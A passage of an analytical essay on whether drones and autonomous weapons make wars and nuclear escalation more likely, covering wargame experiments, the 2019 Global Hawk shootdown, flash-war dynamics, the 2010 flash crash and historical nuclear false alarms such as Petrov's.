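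Drones may even hurt leaders politically when civilians die. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people who read that a weapon was accurate were more disappointed by civilian deaths than people who read that it was inaccurate, although the number of deaths was the same.

The surveys are fairly good evidence that drones do not make Americans much keener on war. They are much weaker evidence about leaders, whose attitudes Walsh and Schulzke did not test. A leader may use drones to avoid a public debate, and a survey that describes an attack to its participants cannot measure the effect of an attack that voters hardly notice. Obama won election on a promise to wind down the large troop deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan, then expanded drone strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. That fits the moral-hazard argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that he was replacing one kind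 of force with another.

### A lost drone and a dead crew

A state's response to losing a drone may affect the risk of catastrophe more than how readily it sends one. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played American military planners in a crisis between the fictional countries of Dakastan, a US ally, and neighbouring Katunia. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died. The teams had 30 minutes to plan a response.

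All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever the aircraft, the chance that those three would be the teams with a dead crew is 1 in 35. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. Two of the crewed-aircraft teams wanted to hit Katunian military sites, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

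Anger was part of the reason. One officer whose team had lost a crew said "The gloves are off", while players on the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill. But the teams mostly discussed how to deter the next attack and control escalation. Even the drone teams thought that doing nothing would look weak, though they considered a strike too dangerous a response to the loss of a machine.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even if the pilot had been rescued. Officers therefore seem to see an attack on a crewed plane as more serious even when no one dies.

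However, the players were planning for a commander, and a president might have overruled them. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to deal with its next move.

### The Global Hawk over the Gulf

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Tension between the two countries had been rising since President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied.

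Trump approved air strikes on Iran after it shot down an unmanned American drone, then cancelled them. He wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him 150 people would probably die. He called this disproportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Lin-Greenberg notes that Trump also said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

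The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. A president with a strike ready did give the empty aircraft as a reason to hold back, but what he would have done if a crew had died is unknown. He may have had other reasons, including a wish to avoid another war in the Middle East, and leaders do not always give their real reasons in public. He also said he was thinking about the Iranians he would kill, so he may have held back partly because of the burden of killing.

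When Iran shot down the drone, the United States still came within minutes of bombing Iran. An Iranian commander said that an American plane carrying about 35 people had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If that is true, the absence of a crew on the drone made Iran more likely to shoot, as well as making the American response milder.

Older cases also show that killing a crew does not make retaliation certain. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, President Nixon sent a large naval force but ordered no strike. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy did not retaliate, though he had considered bombing the missile sites. If the U-2 had been a drone, he would have been under less pressure to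 order an attack that could have led to nuclear war.

### More incidents, but milder ones

Drones may therefore make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. Lin-Greenberg made both claims in a talk about his later book, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. In his article on the wargames, he adds that a state may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if it expects no retaliation, and he reports another wargame in which this happened.

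Whether drones raise the total risk of war depends on how many more aircraft are lost and how much less likely each loss is to start a war. For example, a rival might shoot down one crewed aircraft every ten years, with each loss having a 10% chance of starting a war. If drones replaced the crewed aircraft and the rival shot down eight in the same period, the drones would reduce the risk only if each loss had less than a 1.25% chance of starting a war. The wargames suggest that the chance is lower for a drone, but seven teams are too few to show how much lower, and the surveys do not show how many more missions leaders would order.

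Restraint may also weaken over time. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a state with few drones. His experiments also concern a state that has lost an unarmed drone. When an armed drone kills people, their government has to answer for the deaths, and the pilot's safety makes little difference to it.

### When nobody is flying the aircraft

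Evidence about remotely piloted drones applies only partly to autonomous weapon systems, because a person still decides whether a drone fires, whereas an autonomous weapon system fires without a person deciding on each target.

Walsh and Schulzke expected more autonomy to add little to public support, because it cannot make a pilot who is already far from the battlefield any safer. That reasoning is convincing for air strikes on militants, but less so for fighting that is hard to do by remote control, such as clearing a city while the enemy jams radio links. Autonomous weapons that could replace infantry would save far more of a government's own soldiers than drones do by replacing pilots.

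Robots could also make a war easier to continue. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* (Salinas, 2024), a US Army officer argues that states might fight small wars for longer because nobody will protest to bring the machines home. This is a prediction, but public support for the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan did fall as casualties rose. The survey experiments do not test this prediction, since their questions were about starting an attack, not staying in a war.

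Autonomy could weaken a leader's sense of responsibility more than remote control does. A drone pilot can object to a strike, describe it to investigators or be badly distressed by it, all of which remind a government that it has ordered a killing. If software chose the target, a leader could blame a malfunction. That explanation might give a rival a reason not to retaliate after a real accident, but it would also let a leader pass off a deliberate attack as one.

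In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, many of them cheap decoys that fly a preset route without a remote pilot. NATO aircraft shot some of the drones down. Later that month, according to Estonia, three crewed Russian fighters entered its airspace, and NATO jets intercepted them without firing. This fits the pattern of states shooting more readily at machines, and neither incident led to further fighting. But the drones had flown deep inland and the fighters had not, which may also explain the different responses. The decoys also differ from autonomous weapons because they do not choose targets.

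The restraint that follows the loss of a drone should carry over to autonomous aircraft, since nobody dies in either case, but only if people still choose the response. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to decide, and Trump had about a day. An autonomous aircraft with permission to defend itself could fire back at the missile site within seconds and kill its crew before anyone in either government knew about the incident.

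## How faster decisions can escalate a conflict

If the owner of the missile site also has automatic weapons, the aircraft's return fire could trigger another shot, and the exchange could continue while both governments still believe they are at peace. Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher and former US Army Ranger, warned of such a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading software has helped drive share prices down sharply within minutes.

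A flash war would be a form of inadvertent escalation, in which one side's actions make a conflict more violent though it did not intend or foresee that result. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) use the term more narrowly in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, for a deliberate act that crosses a rival's red line without the attacker realising. They call escalation accidental when a malfunction, a human error or poor control over forces leads to an act that the state never intended. They know of no war that has started by accident.

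### An exchange between two automated forces

Suppose two navies, A and B, patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats and drones. Each has authorised its craft to defend themselves and one another without human approval. The events and timings below are invented.

| Time | What happens | What a person could do with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One of A's drones loses its satellite signal and turns towards B's boats | Radio the other navy, or check whether any other drones have turned |
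| 10 seconds | B's software classifies the turn as an attack, and a boat shoots the drone down | Hold fire and risk losing one uncrewed boat |
| 20 seconds | A's software registers the loss, and another drone sinks the boat | Find out that the first drone was off course |
| 30 seconds to 5 minutes | B's other craft fire on all of A's craft within range, then on the coastal radar guiding them, and kill its crew | Limit the fighting to the craft already involved |
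| 30 minutes | Leaders on both sides learn of the fighting, and each side's records show the other attacking first | Telephone the other side before ordering anything more |

The early pauses risk the smallest losses. During the first 20 seconds, a person could end the incident with the loss of a drone or a boat, and the wargames about downed aircraft suggest that governments tolerate such losses fairly well. Once the radar's crew is dead, A's leaders have a reason to retaliate, and they would have it even if a person had ordered the strike.

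Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a similar exchange between two swarms of drones deployed close together in a crisis. The software would have to react within a split second, and it might react to sunlight that looked like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction. They argue that nobody could test the interaction beforehand. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, supports this by arguing that states hide what their military AI can do, so opposing systems will probably first interact in a real crisis. A navy can test its software against its best guess at the enemy's, but a small error in the guess could change the result.

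Rivals also have few shared expectations about how uncrewed craft should behave. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, an American research organisation's review of past operations, found that such craft can do new things for which states have not yet established norms. With crewed ships, rival navies at least know the rules on how close one may come to another.

A pause would not always stop the exchange, because an officer who saw the same radar picture and feared losing his boats might also fire. The delay is most useful if it allows time for new information, such as a reply over the radio, or time to involve someone with less reason to hurry.

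### Rounds before leaders can intervene

Suppose leaders need 30 minutes to learn of the fighting, understand it and get a stop order to their forces. In that time, there can be 3 replies if each takes 10 minutes, or 180 if each takes 10 seconds.

Real forces would rarely complete 180 rounds. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers 3.4 kilometres in 10 seconds, so craft further apart than that could not trade hits every 10 seconds, although they could fire back as soon as they detected a launch. Ammunition is another limit, since an American destroyer has fewer than 100 missile tubes. Commanders can also restrict where each craft may go and what it may shoot at.

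The calculation also does not account for whether the replies grow or shrink. If each is 10% larger than the last, the violence after three rounds is 1.33 times its original level (1.1³). After 180 rounds it would be about 28 million times that level, but the forces would run out of weapons or targets first. If each reply is 10% smaller than the last, the whole exchange adds up to no more than ten times the first shot, however many rounds there are. Speed therefore makes an exchange far more dangerous if the replies grow, but if they shrink, the exchange may end before any leader hears of it.

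Rules that look sensible separately can cause escalation when they interact. Altmann and Sauer give the example of a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. Two sellers were using pricing software. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first seller's, so each cycle raised both prices by roughly 27%. Neither seller wanted this. The programs updated only about once a day, but the price climbed for weeks because nobody was checking it, so even a slow loop can run out of control if people aren't paying attention.

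A rule of answering each attack with slightly more force, to deter the next one, has the same form. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders show toughness in negotiations by programming stricter red lines into their border drones. Each violation triggers a deeper incursion, which violates another red line, until a world war kills almost everyone. That ending is much less plausible than the first few rounds, because governments would have to hand over almost all control of millions of drones and then fail to stop them as the deaths mounted.

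### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides that prefer peace can still end up fighting. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he fears that the burglar will, and the burglar, who can guess this, has a reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

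Fear of an attack is more dangerous when a side gains more by striking first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 40 in a war if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. Striking first means a certain loss of 40, while waiting means an expected loss of 100 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival is about to attack. The state does better by striking if *p* is above 40%. Now suppose that faster weapons let the attacker destroy most of the defender's forces before they can respond, which cuts the attacker's loss to 20. The state then does better by striking if *p* is above 20%. The rival can do the same calculation, so each state has more reason to expect an attack, and *p* rises as the threshold falls.

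A secure second strike reduces the pressure to strike first. If a state would lose 95 to retaliation even after striking first, it would gain by striking only if it were more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. Specialists call it "strategic stability" when neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable even if no software misread a signal. Swarms could be cheap, spare the attacker's soldiers and come from many directions at once, so the side that attacked first could gain a large advantage. Competition could also push states to reduce human control. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to do so.

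Political scientist Michael Horowitz made a related argument in 2019. According to GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he thought the two features of autonomous weapons that mattered most for stability were faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains how speed in a conventional war could affect nuclear decisions. Leaders who feared losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons might plan to launch on warning or give subordinates the power to launch. Horowitz expects the states least confident in their second strike to take the greatest risks with AI. He also says these claims can't yet be tested empirically because militaries are at too early a stage of using AI in nuclear systems.

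Even a false belief that speed gives an advantage could be enough to escalate a conflict. Singer compares the current belief that AI gives an advantage to whoever attacks first with the belief before the First World War that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. The earlier belief encouraged leaders to move quickly in 1914, but the same technologies then helped to produce four years of trench warfare.

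Fear of an imminent attack seems to have seldom started a war by itself. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 began because one side expected an imminent attack and wanted to strike first. But one of the three was the First World War, so a rare cause of war can still account for a large share of the deaths. Reiter's cases also all come from a time when people had days or weeks to decide.

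### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to almost 1,000 points below its opening level, a drop of about 9%, then recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes. According to a report by US market regulators that September, the market was already nervous when an investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of share prices. The fund had set the program to sell in proportion to trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Other firms' software bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

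At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned, and the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. Some briefly traded for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The early part of the crash fits the idea of a flash war well. Nobody wanted the result, each program was following its instructions, and the danger came from how the programs interacted. The fund's instruction also lacked a limit that a human trader would probably have applied without being told. A weapon ordered to answer every attack, with no instruction about when to stop, would have a similar defect.

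But the recovery is weak evidence for keeping a person in the decision. The exchange's software imposed the halt, and five seconds gave people very little time to think. The halt helped by interrupting everyone at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that an exchange can enforce common rules in this way, but no authority above states can halt a war. Scharre notes that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators installed in markets.

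On 6 May many trading firms' systems paused automatically, which left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. Weapons that stopped firing would reduce the violence, so in that respect a flash war should be easier to stop than a flash crash. But it would be much harder to reverse, because the sinking of a ship cannot be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

### RAND's wargame

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might affect conventional crises. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), they report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

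The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings during the conflict to signal resolve. This is a reason to worry even about leaders who fully understand the risk. A leader who lets machines fire without human approval makes a threat more credible because he can no longer easily hold back. But this also removes the pause in which someone could stop a mistake. The threat also works only if the rival notices the change and understands it.

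RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals rivals send each other, especially attempts to calm a crisis. For example, a commander who turns a ship away may be offering to stop fighting, but software that looks only for threats could classify the move as preparation for another attack. In the game, crewed forces seemed better at deterring an opponent, but players did not necessarily see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment to defend an ally.

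The result shows that experienced analysts could find a plausible way for speed to lead to escalation. A single game cannot show how often that would happen, or whether the same players would have escalated with slower forces. Players also know that nobody will die. RAND calls its study exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a stronger design. In 2023, CSIS ran a series of crisis games as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. But the trial varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, so it did not test the effect of speed either.

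### How a conventional war could become nuclear

An exchange between drones becomes catastrophic only if it grows into a much larger war, and the quickest way for that to happen may be an attack on something connected with nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer expect that swarms could attack missile launchers, command centres, antennas and sensors. The attacker might not intend a nuclear war at all. The effect would depend on what it hit:

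- Destroying an early-warning radar or satellite leaves a state less able to tell whether nuclear missiles are on their way. Its leaders may wonder whether the attacker blinded them on purpose, and they have less information with which to dismiss a false alarm.
- If command centres or communications fail, leaders may fear that they will soon be unable to order retaliation. They then have a reason to order it early or to let local commanders decide.
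- An attack on missiles, bombers or submarines reduces the force that would retaliate. Leaders who think they are about to lose the rest have a reason to use it first.

An attacker can damage a rival's nuclear systems without knowing it, because some equipment has both conventional and nuclear uses. American satellites that warn of nuclear attack also detect the short-range missiles fired in conventional wars. China's DF-26 missile can carry either type of warhead, so a strike on a conventional battery might destroy nuclear missiles. Software that picked targets by their military value in a conventional battle could rank a DF-26 battery or a link to an early-warning satellite highly, and the people who wrote its rules might not have considered what the rival would infer from the loss.

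Weapons built to hunt nuclear forces would cause more alarm. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes conventional weapons that could loiter near an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers and strike quickly once the president gave an order. He thinks such weapons might let the United States manage with fewer nuclear ones. The launchers' owner, however, would see them as a threat to its second strike from the moment they arrived. Horowitz doubts that finding the launchers would be enough, since the attacker would have to track many of them across a large country at the same time and hit them before they moved. But a frightened government might act before it knew whether such an attack could succeed.

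Two Ukrainian attacks show that strikes on nuclear-related forces do not automatically lead to nuclear war. In May 2024, a drone damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and in June 2025, drones hidden in lorries destroyed or damaged bombers that Russia can use to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons either time. But these attacks are only a partial test, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear that a nuclear first strike would follow. They also had days to consider their response.

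A state could also turn to nuclear weapons because it was losing badly. Horowitz accepts that a fast conventional war could increase the pressure to use them, but he notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat. He argues that even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence, though the risk is greater where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

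Even without autonomous weapons, a war could move too fast for its leaders. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange and nobody is later sure what caused the war. Neither side in the story had deployed fully autonomous weapons. In such a war, people would formally make every nuclear decision, but without having had time to understand the events they were responding to.

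### Time gained for leaders

Faster software could also give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz argues that they would depend less on snap judgement if software recognised a missile launch sooner. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, agrees that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to calm a crisis, but warns that its false alarms could increase the risk.

In Blair's timeline, about three minutes pass between the satellites' first detection and the warning teams' report, so even perfect software could save no more than three minutes at this stage. It could not make the ground radars detect the missiles sooner, because the missiles must first come into view. Adding three minutes to the seven the president has in that timeline would still be a large improvement, and software might save a little more time by helping staff prepare the briefing.

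New weapons could cancel out the gain. Singer warns that hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave less than ten minutes for a decision. He probably overstates the loss for a country with good satellites, since most of these gliders are launched on rockets that the satellites can see. But the gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radars would detect them later, and a president would have to rely on satellites alone for longer.

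The argument that faster software gives people more time to think is strongest for nuclear warning, where a person makes the final decision. It does not apply to a weapon that fires as soon as its software detects a threat, because nobody has a chance to use the time saved. Even in nuclear warning, a government could choose to respond sooner instead of thinking for longer.

### Decades of automatic defences

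American warships have carried the Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, since about 1980. Neither it nor similar missile defences have started a war. Mistakes have happened, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but none set off a chain of automatic replies. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) argues that common fears about military AI do not account for how armed forces use weapons, as part of a larger process with other controls.

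The record is good evidence that a state can keep a machine authorised to fire for many years without disaster. But most of these defences shoot at missiles and other objects that are already attacking. When a Phalanx destroys a missile, the other side loses a weapon it had already fired, and no enemy machine responds. Altmann and Sauer add that the defences are fixed in place or mounted on ships, and that what they may do is tightly limited. The exchange in the strait requires two rival forces, each with permission to shoot at the other's craft, and Phalanx has seldom been used in that situation.

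More recently, the 2026 American war with Iran showed that very fast targeting can take place within a war that lasts for months and does not become nuclear. US forces used AI to help find targets and struck more than 10,000 of them in the first four weeks, while Iran used it to aim drones and missiles. Singer quotes a military analysis that called the fighting a "90-second war", repeated over several months. But leaders had already chosen to fight, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war could not show whether speed would have pushed two nuclear powers into nuclear war.

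### Limits and cut-offs

Engineers could build a pause into the weapons. For example, a swarm might need a person's permission to fire more than twice in ten minutes, or to shoot at anything on land. In the invented exchange, the second rule would have stopped B's craft from attacking the radar and killing the radar's crew, even if no officer had been watching.

States could adopt some of these limits without an agreement. A chain of automatic replies needs both sides to keep replying, so a limit on one side's weapons can break it. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly thought the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to do so or broke its word.

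A state that limits its own weapons may lose more of them. If the rival's attack was deliberate, the swarm would stop defending itself while the rival kept firing, and a rival that knew the limit could plan around it. Limits therefore suit cheap, uncrewed craft better than a ship with 300 people on board. They also suit peacetime patrols better than war, when commanders will want to remove them. Horowitz suggests reducing the risk of misunderstanding through an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 accord that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. It would let rivals share information about the systems they deploy. It could prevent some accidents and help officials explain others afterwards, but talks between officials would be too slow to interrupt an exchange of fire that lasted five minutes.

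Altmann and Sauer consider stricter limits, such as an agreement to keep swarms from interacting and to exclude nuclear weapons from their targets. They doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of military power, and they prefer a complete ban. Their doubt is convincing for a rule that kept swarms apart, since fighting other swarms may be one of their main purposes. A rule against automatic attacks on nuclear forces and early-warning sites would sacrifice less military power, because a commander could still order such an attack. To follow that rule, however, the software would have to recognise those sites, including any that a rival has hidden or also uses for conventional war.

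## False nuclear alarms and the people who stopped them

Warning systems have often reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Someone caught the mistake in every case that has become public, and a few of those people are widely credited with saving the world. Their stories are the best-known evidence that a person makes a good safeguard, but some of the details are legend, and in most cases other checks remained before a launch.

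### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped signal charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Burr and Blanton (2002) point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the US Navy did not know the submarines it was hunting carried nuclear torpedoes. The false alarm came from B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, who believed that a war had started, although no machine had reported an attack.

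Accounts conflict on what Savitsky did next. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, said the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. In his account in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky shouted "We will die, but we will sink them all", then controlled himself, consulted two other officers and decided to surface. One was Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

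Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that the danger came after B-59 surfaced that night. American planes flew low over its tower, firing cannon and shining searchlights. Savitsky thought he was under attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

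The National Security Archive (2022), whose researcher interviewed Ketov, notes that neither Ketov nor Orlov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he left his role out of his only public account, a talk in 1997. He said the captain might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the planes were firing at the submarine or past it.

In the popular version, Arkhipov blocked a launch that needed the consent of three officers. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* adds that the consent of two would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. Neither Orlov nor Ketov described a vote. The line that Arkhipov "saved the world" comes from Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, who gave it to reporters in 2002 as a "sound bite", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

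The B-59 incident probably came closer to the use of a nuclear weapon than any of the later alarms. The torpedo crew would still have had to receive the order and obey it, but nobody in Moscow could have stopped them. The case is good evidence for having a second person in a decision, but it does not show that people are safer than machines. A captain under great strain created the danger, and it ended because a colleague could see something the captain could not and, in part, because a stairway was blocked.

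### Test data on the live screens, November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters, assesses warnings of missile attack through three levels of conference call. One sensor's report is enough for the first level. The second normally requires support from a different type of sensor, and the third brings in the president. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, give yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 totaling 999 calls at the first level and six at the second. They know of none at the third.

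On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The pattern looked like an all-out attack, and the same picture appeared at three other command centres, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

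Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Eight minutes after the data appeared, NORAD was confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. NORAD later told a senator that its officers had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start. Nobody had told the president or the defence secretary about it, so the alarm stopped well short of a launch decision.

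NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers wrongly reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

Early on 3 June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip apparently failed at NORAD. NORAD's computer regularly sent other headquarters messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero. The fault replaced some zeros with twos, so Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw reports of 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position and waited, while the Pacific commander's took off even though officers had already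 judged the warning false. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again.

Officers could tell the messages were wrong because the sensors had shown nothing unusual. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that more false alerts were possible, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of irreversible action. His confidence went beyond the evidence, since a Pentagon official would not rule out to reporters that an American alert could set off a Soviet one, which might then have seemed to confirm the original warning.

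Robert Gates, who had worked for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, tells the best-known story about these alarms in his memoir. In his account, military assistant William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

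The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because a White House memo written that week, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the conference call in the early morning, and Odom wrote that he had listened in. But Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, so he may have merged two alarms. If Gates's account is broadly right, Brzezinski believed the warning until sensor data changed his mind, so he was not the safeguard.

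### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites reported one American missile, then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov called his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

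Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, rejects the popular story that only Petrov stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles, which appears in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Podvig writes on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and that at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it. If all of them had believed it, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command preparing its forces to retaliate, but Podvig says Soviet plans required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before a launch.

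Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig describes the Soviet procedure in more detail, and his account is more convincing. But he is too confident when he writes that someone higher up would certainly have recognised the mistake, because he accepts in the same article that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

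### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

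The 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm is the only case Barrett and colleagues know of in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. It is less clear how seriously Yeltsin considered launching, because much of the story depends on his own remark to reporters. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and a single missile would have been an odd way to begin a nuclear war. But Russian planners worried that one missile exploding at high altitude might blind their radars before a larger attack.

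### What an alarm means

How likely an attack is after an alarm depends partly on how likely it was before. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

chance of attack given an alarm = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day. If the chance of an attack on such a day is 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 days would bring about one real attack and 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would therefore signal a real attack.

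Now suppose a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10 false alarms. An alarm from the same equipment would now be correct about 91% of the time.

Other evidence can bring the figure down again. Suppose radars would have detected the missiles by now in 95% of real attacks, but they show nothing. The odds of an attack fall from 10:1 to about 1:2, or a 33% chance. If small salvos are also 25 times as common in false alarms as in real attacks, a report of only five missiles cuts the chance to about 2%. An officer who knew this could reasonably dismiss an alarm even during a crisis.

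But background knowledge can also be wrong. If leaders believe the daily chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will read an alarm as a 91% chance of attack instead of the correct 9%. Something like this could have happened in 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks before Petrov's alarm, and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly expected an American attack, according to GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). A duty officer who shared that expectation would have had more reason to believe the alarm.

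American procedure contained a similar danger. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of them could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so a false warning from one faulty sensor could be enough to justify that confidence. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

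### Whether a program could have replaced Petrov

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that machines often lack people's understanding of context, and they cite Petrov as an example. He suspected a malfunction because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack and the radars had not detected them.

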